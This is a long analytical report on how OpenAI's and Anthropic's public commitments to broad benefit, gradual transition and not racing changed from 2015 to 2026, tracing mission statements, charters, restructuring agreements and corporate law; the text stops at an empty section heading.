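# How OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to broad benefit, gradual transition and not racing changed, 2015 to 2026

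## Which documents carry the commitments, and who can change them

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable general AI models of their time. Both are based in San Francisco. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) set the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* later proposed turning that arm into a more conventional company. The attorneys general of two states negotiated over the plan, and their conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings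 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced the outcome, a nonprofit foundation in control of a business named OpenAI Group.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Trustees with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The company offered shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 through its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

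OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public promises about their purpose and how they will pursue it. This report covers three of these mission-level commitments: broad benefit, gradual transition and not racing. It does not cover rules for a single model or product.

The first commitment is broad benefit, the promise that the gains from advanced AI will reach everyone, whether as money, access or a say in decisions. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to using its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The second is a gradual transition, in which powerful AI arrives in steps small enough for people and institutions to adapt to each. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive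 level of AI capability".

The third commitment is not to race. OpenAI's Charter expressed concern about a late competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic's early wording on pace was looser. *Core views* said that the company "might prefer" slower progress, which is more a wish than a promise, and that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

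| Date | Issued by | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI | Founding announcement |
| Yearly | OpenAI's nonprofit | Tax return, with a statement of mission |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Charter |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Announcement of the "capped-profit" arm, with a limit on investors' returns |
| 2021 | Anthropic | First certificate of incorporation |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Essay on planning for AGI |
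| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First Responsible Scaling Policy, tying more capable models to safety measures |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | First restructuring plan |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Revised restructuring plan |
| 27 October 2025 | California Attorney General and OpenAI | Memorandum of understanding |
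| 28 October 2025 | Delaware Department of Justice | Statement of no objection, with conditions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Announcement of the completed restructuring |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 April 2026 | Altman, for OpenAI | *Our principles* |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | Confidential draft of the stock-market filing |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Public stock-market filing (Form S-1) |

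### Texts a company can rewrite by itself

A company can edit a blog post whenever it likes, and no general rule obliges it to announce the edit. OpenAI's founding announcement is an example. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same ending. On OpenAI's own site the sentence now stops at "as possible", under the original date and with no note of a change, so the edit is visible only because other people kept copies. It may have been meant only to tidy an awkward phrase, but it removed the sentence's one word about safety.

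A reader would also have little basis for suing over a blog post, because a general statement of aims is not a contract. Regulators can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but they would have to show that the statement misled people in a way that affected their choices. That would be hard to show for a stated hope of benefiting humanity.

The OpenAI Charter also began as a web page. Its name is confusing because lawyers also call a company's certificate of incorporation its "charter", and the California memorandum uses the word in both senses. The Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and a company does not take one on just by publishing a statement on its website.

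The Charter gained some legal backing in 2025. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that the new company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and the Delaware Department of Justice included the use of those principles in its conditions. But edits to the Charter are not on California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice. Delaware asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes editing a principle.

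A safety policy is a more detailed promise, usually with thresholds and procedures. Anthropic announced in *Core views* that it planned "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it published the Responsible Scaling Policy six months later. The company writes this policy and can revise it. But since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines for breaches. These duties apply to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, which can be a separate document from its voluntary policy.

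An American nonprofit describes its mission in the tax return it files each year with the Internal Revenue Service, and the public can read these returns. The nonprofit may change the wording each year, but the older returns stay on record, so readers can compare them. Anthropic has no equivalent series because it has never been a nonprofit (Willison, 2026). The tax authority can penalize a nonprofit for a false return, but a false return doesn't give ordinary members of the public the right to sue over the mission.

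### Texts that other people must approve, file or enforce

A certificate of incorporation creates a company and fixes its purpose. The board, and usually the stockholders, must vote to amend it, and the company must file the new text with the state, from which anyone can order a copy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the conduct of AI companies, ordered copies of Anthropic's certificate, including past versions, for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Willison used them to identify a change in the company's stated purpose. It was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version and for humanity's long-term benefit in every later version up to 2024.

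The commitments therefore depend as much on who holds the votes as on the text. Stein-Perlman found that changing the certificate's terms on the trust required both 75% of the board and a special vote of stockholders. Under the October 2026 filing, a single share held by a company of Anthropic's co-founders now carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the new rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

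OpenAI's nonprofit has its own certificate. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain's campaign against the original restructuring plan, quotes the nonprofit's stated purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit has no stockholders to sue its directors. In Delaware, the elected attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

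Trustees get their powers from a trust agreement, which is private unless somebody publishes it. Stein-Perlman could buy the certificate in 2024 but could not see the agreement. Anthropic expected the trustees to make most amendments together with the board or the stockholders, but it also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company can enforce the agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public, whose interests the trustees are there to weigh, has no such right under the terms Anthropic has described.

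OpenAI's memorandum with California ends only if both sides consent in writing. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the business, a change to the mission in the business's certificate, a cut in the nonprofit's own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice goes only to the state, but OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Because OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties, enforcement depends heavily on how much the attorney general at the time cares about it.

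A securities filing is meant to inform investors. Anthropic's first draft was confidential, but every revision after the public filing in October was public. A reader can therefore compare Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the text of a week earlier and find even small edits, such as a new date for creating the employees' class of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for what a company writes in such a filing, but investors can sue if a material statement in it was false or misleading when the offering took effect. If a company described its good intentions honestly and later abandoned them, it may not have misled anyone, and investors may then have no such claim. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus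 and was not bound by it.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that state a public benefit in their certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

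The law makes this duty easy to meet. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that at least some person of sound judgment could accept. They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. The company must report its progress to stockholders at least every two years, using objectives and standards chosen by its board. It doesn't have to show the report to anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

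Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Going public therefore made it much easier for Anthropic's stockholders to qualify. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 of the 980 million shares on sale, and many funds can meet that threshold. But a fund that bought the stock for its return might not sue to make the company earn less.

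Courts had said little about these questions before 29 July 2026, when a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on the sale of a public benefit corporation. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price. Cook held that the doctrine could not apply where the law requires directors to balance other interests too, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) adds that Cook raised the possibility of stricter review but decided the case under the statute's lenient standard.

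The ruling gives directors more room to put a mission ahead of money, but no one can use it to make them do so. Anthropic had acknowledged this limit in 2023, when it wrote that the corporate form makes balancing the two "legally permissible" but doesn't make directors answerable to the public. It offered the trust as a remedy.

OpenAI's remedy is a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. It requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, not stockholders' financial interests. The two attorneys general insisted on this, and Not For Private Gain's *November update* called it "a critical foundational requirement". Directors follow the ordinary balancing rule on every other question, including who shares in the profits.

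### Five labels for what happens to a promise

Larkspur, an invented developer, has a 2020 safety policy that contains the sentence "We will wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it." If the 2025 policy has the same 60 days, Larkspur has *kept* the promise. If the sentence now reads "We will allow suitable time before release", Larkspur has *reworded* the promise. Rewording can make a promise stricter or looser, and here it is looser. If Larkspur will wait 60 days only if its main rivals do too, it has made the promise *conditional*. If Larkspur deletes the sentence but signs a contract with a regulator that contains the same waiting period, or hands the decision to an outside committee, it has *moved* the promise, which may be stronger or weaker as a result. Larkspur has *dropped* the promise if it announces that the waiting period is over, or replaces the whole policy with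 one that omits it, without moving it elsewhere.

More than one label can apply to the same change. For example, a 30-day wait that depends on rivals is both reworded and conditional. The labels describe only the text of a commitment, not whether the company follows it. Larkspur could leave its sentence unchanged and still break its promise by releasing a model after a week.

A company does not necessarily drop a promise by leaving it out of a newer document. If Larkspur publishes an essay about its values that doesn't mention the 60 days, the policy still stands. Similarly, Altman did not mention the Charter in *Our principles*, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated the essay as a new statement of what the company is for. But Altman withdrew no commitments in the essay, and he promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Six months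 before the essay, OpenAI had also agreed with California to publish the Charter. In 2025, critics of the restructuring reviewed the safeguards at stake in Not For Private Gain's *Follow up* and marked the future of the promise to stop and assist a rival as "Unknown". That was more accurate than saying OpenAI had dropped the promise.

An amended and restated certificate entirely replaces the old one, and a new numbered version of a safety policy usually replaces the previous version, so leaving a commitment out of the new text normally removes it. Under a clause in the California memorandum, no other understanding on its subject binds the parties. If OpenAI gave the state's lawyers an assurance during the negotiations that was not written into the text, California cannot enforce it under that agreement.

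## How OpenAI's wording on broad benefit changed, 2015 to 2026

A company can share the benefits of AI by giving away profits or paying for things people need (money), by letting everyone use the technology (access), or by giving outsiders a say in what it builds (control). Someone who uses a free chatbot, for example, has access but no claim on the company's profits and no vote on its decisions. OpenAI has promised all three at one time or another, often calling them just "benefits".

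OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement was mostly about access. In a passage that Wikipedia quotes, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as evenly distributed as possible, so it wanted to distribute AI itself. In its first tax return, for 2016, it wrote about distributing AI's *benefits*, which could mean any of the three.

### The mission statement in the tax returns

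OpenAI's nonprofit states its mission each year in its tax return, Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected these statements for 2016 to 2024 and showed every edit between them.

The 2016 answer opened by repeating the founding announcement's goal, including the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to see AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

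| Phrase in the mission statement | Tax years whose returns contain it |
| --- | --- |
| "openly share our plans and capabilities" | 2016 and 2017 |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | 2016 to 2023 |
| "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | 2016 to 2023 |
| "safe AI technology" | 2016 to 2023 |
| "safely benefits humanity" | 2022 and 2023 |
| "benefits all of humanity" | 2024 |

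OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness first. It is missing from the data for the 2018 return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. An OpenAI officer signed that return in November 2019. By then, OpenAI had published a weaker promise of openness in its Charter, where it undertook to provide "public goods", including most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

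In its mission statement for 2020, OpenAI shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The edit for 2021 mattered more because it changed OpenAI's own role from helping the world build safe AI to a commitment to "develop and responsibly deploy" it. OpenAI had already begun offering its models to selected outside developers in 2020, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, so the new wording reflected a change already made in the business.

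OpenAI did not add "safely" to its mission statement until its return for 2022. In the statement for 2021, which Intellispect reproduces, OpenAI planned to build AI that "benefits humanity", and in the 2022 return it changed this to "safely benefits humanity". It probably chose the word in 2023, since it had asked for an extension until November 2023 to file that return and listed ChatGPT among the year's achievements.

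The word "safely" appears in only two of the eight returns from before 2024, according to the texts printed in a Fortune article by Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The article wrongly claims that the word was in every earlier filing. All eight returns did contain "safe AI technology", so Gioino was right that the 2024 version removed every reference to safety from the mission statement. The headline also overcounts the changes by one, since the six versions the article prints make five changes.

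The 2024 version is a single sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." It appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Although the return covers 2024, Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. He had signed the 2023 return, the last with the longer statement, in November 2024. The old wording still appears on the second page of the 2024 return, where OpenAI explained that it had set up a safety committee because it recognized the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

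### What the loss of "safely" means

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the shorter statement. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he wrote that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting its profits above the safety of its products. He pointed out that OpenAI had also removed the phrase about financial return, and that the edit coincided with its conversion into a more conventional business. He also argued that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither organization's mission includes it.

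Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." The quote looks like a reply to Ebrahim, but OpenAI (2024) had published it in its first restructuring plan, almost eleven months before Altman signed the return. OpenAI was explaining a change it dated to 2019. By its account, it rephrased the mission that year as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and included safety in the method for achieving it, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the ...".

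The short sentence predates 2019, since it appears in the 2018 Charter. It was also the nonprofit's legal purpose before the restructuring, as Not For Private Gain noted in its open letter. For seven years OpenAI's Charter and tax returns gave different missions, until OpenAI changed the returns to match the Charter in November 2025. This explanation fits the dates better than Ebrahim's. OpenAI was also still using the word with regulators. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity".

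The phrase about financial return is better evidence for Ebrahim, although it points to an earlier date, because the promise had stopped fitting OpenAI's business years before OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it needed to show that its technology could generate revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital, "So we built our first product." Yet its tax returns for 2020 through 2023 still described it as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The 2022 tax return also extended the idea to OpenAI's related organizations, which it said had to follow principles of safety and broad benefit "unencumbered by profit incentives". That makes the phrase hard to defend as a description of the nonprofit alone, which sold nothing.

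Ebrahim's point about accountability is harder to answer. A condition in the California Attorney General's memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions, which excludes stockholders' interests whether or not the mission contains the word "safely". But this rule gives a court or an attorney general little to measure a decision against. A director could defend a risky release by arguing that humanity would gain from having the product sooner, and the mission's wording doesn't rule out that argument.

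### The Charter and the 2023 essay

The Charter's first principle, headed "Broadly distributed benefits", commits OpenAI to use any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all". Despite the heading, the principle does not promise to distribute anything in particular, and this commitment applies only if AGI is deployed and OpenAI has some influence over how. The principle also commits OpenAI not to enable harmful uses of "AI or AGI", or uses that "unduly concentrate power". Because this second commitment covers AI as well as AGI, it applied from the day of publication.

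Neither part mentions profits or guarantees anyone the use of OpenAI's systems. The Charter limits what OpenAI may help others do, but it doesn't give the public a say. Under the same principle, OpenAI also promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. This promise addresses who might divert the benefits but doesn't specify what they are. The Charter also allows for someone else to deliver them, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

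OpenAI was much more specific in its February 2023 essay on planning for AGI. OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, its governance and the chance to use it all to be "widely and fairly shared". Of all its texts on broad benefit, this one separates the three meanings most clearly. The essay also has something concrete on each of them:

- On money, OpenAI described its limit on investors' returns as partly "a way to share the benefits with society". It added that its nonprofit could sponsor the world's most comprehensive experiment in universal basic income, meaning regular payments to everyone without conditions.
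- On access, it planned to promote use of its models by selling developers a connection to them and by releasing some as open source. It expected wider access to decentralize power as well.
- On control, it called for public consultation on major decisions. It hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on the outer limits of how people may use AI, and planned experiments in gathering outside opinion until then.

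Most of this is still a statement of wishes. OpenAI "wanted" fair sharing and hoped for "a global conversation" about how to achieve it. "Fairly" is also looser than the "evenly" OpenAI used in its tax returns at the time, because a fair distribution may not give everyone about the same amount, and people disagree about what fairness requires.

### The 2026 texts

Three of the five principles that Altman set out in April 2026 are about broad benefit. Under "Democratization", OpenAI promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Altman added that giving everyone access is not enough, and that key decisions about AI must be made through "democratic processes" and with "egalitarian principles", not by AI labs alone. This goes further on control than the Charter, in which OpenAI promised only not to make the concentration of power worse. It is also vaguer, because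 Altman did not identify the key decisions or the processes, or commit OpenAI to accept a result it disliked.

Under OpenAI's "Empowerment" principle, users should be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks with our services" and have wide freedom in how they use them. This promise is partly conditional, because Altman could imagine periods in which OpenAI would trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI.

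Under "Universal prosperity", Altman wanted "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". He expected people to create new wealth once they had easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power behind it. He thought that for everyone to take part, governments "may need to consider new economic models" and the industry must build enormous amounts of infrastructure to make AI cheaper. He said the same belief in prosperity was the reason for some of OpenAI's odder business decisions, including buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. On this account, OpenAI's expansion is a way of keeping the promise, so the promise is hard to use as a limit on expansion.

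In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said it offers ChatGPT for free to enable broad participation, and reported that more of its users earn under $100,000 a year than over it. It also committed to work with policymakers on ideas such as tax changes, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and public wealth funds, which are state investment funds whose returns go to the public.

Five days later, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), published a plan with three goals, *Built for broad benefit*. The goal that concerns access most directly is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The others are to accelerate the economy while working to see that the gains are widely shared, and to build an AI system that can increasingly automate research. They wrote of distributing the benefits of AI "as widely as possible", which is close to the old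 tax-return phrase but omits "evenly". They also wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which is a weaker commitment than a share itself.

| Text | Money | Access | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding announcement, 2015 | Nothing specific | AI itself, distributed broadly and evenly | AI as an extension of individual wills |
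| Tax returns for 2016 to 2023 | Possibly, as part of AI's "benefits" | Possibly, as part of AI's "benefits" | None |
| Charter, 2018 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | OpenAI will avoid enabling undue concentration of power |
| Planning essay, 2023 | An aim, with the limit on investors' returns as one means | An aim, through wider availability of models | An aim, with public consultation on major decisions |
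| Tax return for 2024 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | None |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | Prosperity for all, perhaps with new economic models from governments | AI for everyone, through OpenAI's products | Democratic processes for key decisions |
| *Built for broad benefit*, June 2026 | An opportunity for a meaningful share | A personal AGI for everyone | Widely distributed power and public oversight |

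### From sharing proceeds to supplying a product?

This history can be read as a move from sharing OpenAI's proceeds to supplying its product. The 2023 essay includes a limit on profits and a possible basic income experiment, while the 2026 plan includes a personal AGI. OpenAI explained part of the change in 2024, when it wrote that releasing products had let it start delivering the "benefits" part of its mission without waiting for AGI. Using ChatGPT had become one of the benefits, whereas the Charter seemed to expect the benefits after AGI arrived.

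The tax returns show a similar change in what OpenAI counted as good works. In the return for 2020, OpenAI presented its service for developers as a way to explore the strengths and limits of its technology. In the return for 2024, it cited the free release of its o1-mini model as evidence of its commitment to making AI's benefits widely available.

OpenAI also shared benefits mostly through access to its products. According to its returns, the nonprofit gave about $21 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, with annual totals ranging from $75,000 in 2021 to $10.25 million in 2020. In the 2023 return, OpenAI also listed more than $15 million in grants and service credits among achievements made through its for-profit arm. By the end of 2024, according to OpenAI, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them for free. The free service reaches far more people than the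 grants could have, but it is also how the company finds paying customers.

But OpenAI's founding texts had less to do with money than this reading implies. The 2015 announcement was about spreading AI itself, and the Charter did not promise anyone a share of the profits. The firmest wording on money came later, with the 2019 limit on investors' returns and OpenAI's 2023 description of it. Offering everyone a product is closer to the 2015 announcement than paying everyone a dividend would be. One difference is that in 2015 OpenAI presented itself as not needing to earn money from the technology it wanted to spread.

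In the 2026 passages on new economic models, Altman wrote that prosperity might require governments to change the economy, and OpenAI brought up public wealth funds. These passages are also hard to reconcile with the reading that OpenAI simply replaced money with access. The change was in who would share out the gains. In 2023 OpenAI presented its own structure as one way to do so. In the 2026 texts it supplies the product and the infrastructure, and looks mainly to governments for redistribution. The OpenAI Foundation still has a stake in the company and gives money away, but *Our principles* mentions it only as a source of funds for resilience.

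A reasonable argument for this division of labor is that governments can tax every AI company, while OpenAI can share only its own profits, and that voters have more control over a tax than over a company's philanthropy. But OpenAI cannot keep such a promise by itself. If no legislature creates a wealth fund, people will have access to OpenAI's products but no share of the proceeds, and OpenAI will not have broken its promise.

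Access may also be a poor substitute for income if the technology works as OpenAI expects. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A personal AGI might let its owner start a business or do the work of a whole team, as Altman hopes. It might also reduce what employers will pay the owner, because every other person and company would have one too. Which effect is larger would depend on who owns the computing power and what it costs to use.

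The passages on democratic decisions are also evidence against the product reading, because selling subscriptions can't give people democratic control. Even so, Altman often treated access as the way to spread power. He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold decentralized power, and said OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Altman and Pachocki likewise moved from the value of widely shared power to the importance of access, though they added public oversight and open ecosystems. People who use AI on OpenAI's computers gain abilities from it but no control over the system, which the company can alter, restrict or withdraw.

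### Fewer mentions of AGI

The Charter mentions AGI 12 times, while Altman's essay *Our principles* mentions it twice. Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* includes this comparison, following a report in Business Insider, and both counts are correct. The essay is also more than twice as long as the Charter, so mentions of AGI fell even more steeply relative to length. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* called the near absence of the term curious, given that OpenAI was created to achieve AGI for humanity's benefit. heise online concluded that the company's principles were now less about a future AGI and more about power and the present.

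The numbers do reflect a change in what the commitments apply to. In the Charter, OpenAI's main promise about benefits concerned the deployment of AGI, so for years OpenAI could say that the promise was not yet due. Altman's principles apply to the AI that people use now. OpenAI had already described this change in 2024, when it called the mission "a continuous objective" that went beyond building any one system. The promise now applies sooner, but outsiders no longer have a specific moment at which to check whether OpenAI has kept it.

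The numbers do not show that OpenAI gave up on AGI or changed its mission. One of the two mentions of AGI in Altman's essay is in the mission sentence, which has the same wording as in the 2024 tax return. The count excludes "truly general AI" and "superintelligence", which Altman used for similar or more powerful systems. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki mentioned AGI six times in their plan, whose goals included automating more of OpenAI's research.

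Counting mentions also misses changes in meaning. The Charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and in the 2024 restructuring plan it returned to the Charter's definition. Altman and Pachocki did not define the term. They wrote that AI should help people pursue their own goals, and that deciding what is worth doing would remain a key role for humans. A "personal AGI" could therefore be a system that does most jobs better than its owner, or a very good assistant. The second would be much easier for OpenAI to give to everyone on Earth.

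## Who receives OpenAI's profits and who controls the company

OpenAI made its firmest promise about money in its contracts with investors, which from 2019 to 2025 limited how much each investor could earn and gave anything above the limits to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the limits in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in the company instead and kept the power to choose the company's directors.

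### The capped-profit design of 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff, then about 100 people, into a new partnership called OpenAI LP. The partnership could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake, while the nonprofit's board controlled it. Profits were to flow in three steps:

1. Each investor agreed in advance on a cap, meaning a maximum return stated as a multiple of the investment.
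2. When OpenAI had profits to distribute, investors and employees would receive payouts until they reached their caps.
3. All further profit would go to the nonprofit.

The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, could earn at most 100 times what they invested, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds, so the 100-fold cap did not cover everyone, though people often describe it that way. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the 100-fold cap rise over time.

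OpenAI's announcement put the nonprofit last in the order of payment but did not give the order among the others. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a page from an investment research firm, lists the earliest investors and employees first, followed by Microsoft. If that is right, the nonprofit would have received none of the surplus until several large claims had been paid.

The nonprofit also had power over the payments. Investors and employees signed paperwork that began with a large purple box warning that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors at all.

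### How a cap was meant to discourage dangerous risks

In its 2023 planning essay, OpenAI presented the cap on investors' returns as a safety measure as well as a way to share benefits. The cap was meant to remove the incentive to "attempt to capture value without bound and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

Suppose an investor's payout is capped at $1 billion and the stake is already worth that much. OpenAI is considering a release that is equally likely to double the company's value or destroy it. Without the cap, the investor would end up with either $2 billion or nothing, an average of $1 billion, the same as now. With the cap, the investor would end up with either $1 billion or nothing, and so should oppose the release.

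But an investor with the same cap and a stake worth $50 million could gain as much from the same gamble as an ordinary shareholder. Because the cap was 100-fold, it therefore discouraged risk only after enormous success. It also did nothing about motives other than investors' returns, such as wanting to be first.

The nonprofit had authority over the company regardless of how close anyone was to a profit cap. OpenAI wrote in the same essay that the nonprofit could override for-profit interests and even "cancel our equity obligations to shareholders if needed for safety". Three months later, Altman told Congress that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (quoted in the open letter Not For Private Gain, 2025). Microsoft's license did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it.

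### From the 2024 funding to the 2025 recapitalization

By October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and nonprofit groups, cited reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the cap. OpenAI similarly said it was changing its structure because it needed far more capital and investors at that scale wanted conventional shares.

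Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, over two months before OpenAI published a plan in December. Under that plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had a large endowment but no special say over the technology.

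Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to stop this in April 2025. It mainly argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose concerned how AGI turned out, so no sum of money could serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. It also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

OpenAI gave up part of the plan on 5 May 2025. The nonprofit would stay in control, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a separate petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

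Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the revised plan, and both states agreed in October 2025 not to object. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General covers much the same ground as Delaware's published list. Besides the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the duties to give notice and publish reports, the main terms are:

- **The board.** The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. It has these powers through a special class of shares, Class N.
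- **Vetoes.** OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or a material part of it, or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that can vote on directors.
- **Releases.** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.
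- **Resources.** The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- **Independence.** Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and within a year a second Foundation director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- **Meetings.** Senior executives must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

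The two states bargained mostly over control and safety. Neither California's agreement nor Delaware's list limits investors' returns or sets a minimum for the Foundation's shareholding, though California made its consent conditional on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It would probably have to notify California first, since giving them up would change who controls the company, but the agreement does not require California's approval.

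### A 26% stake with power over the whole board

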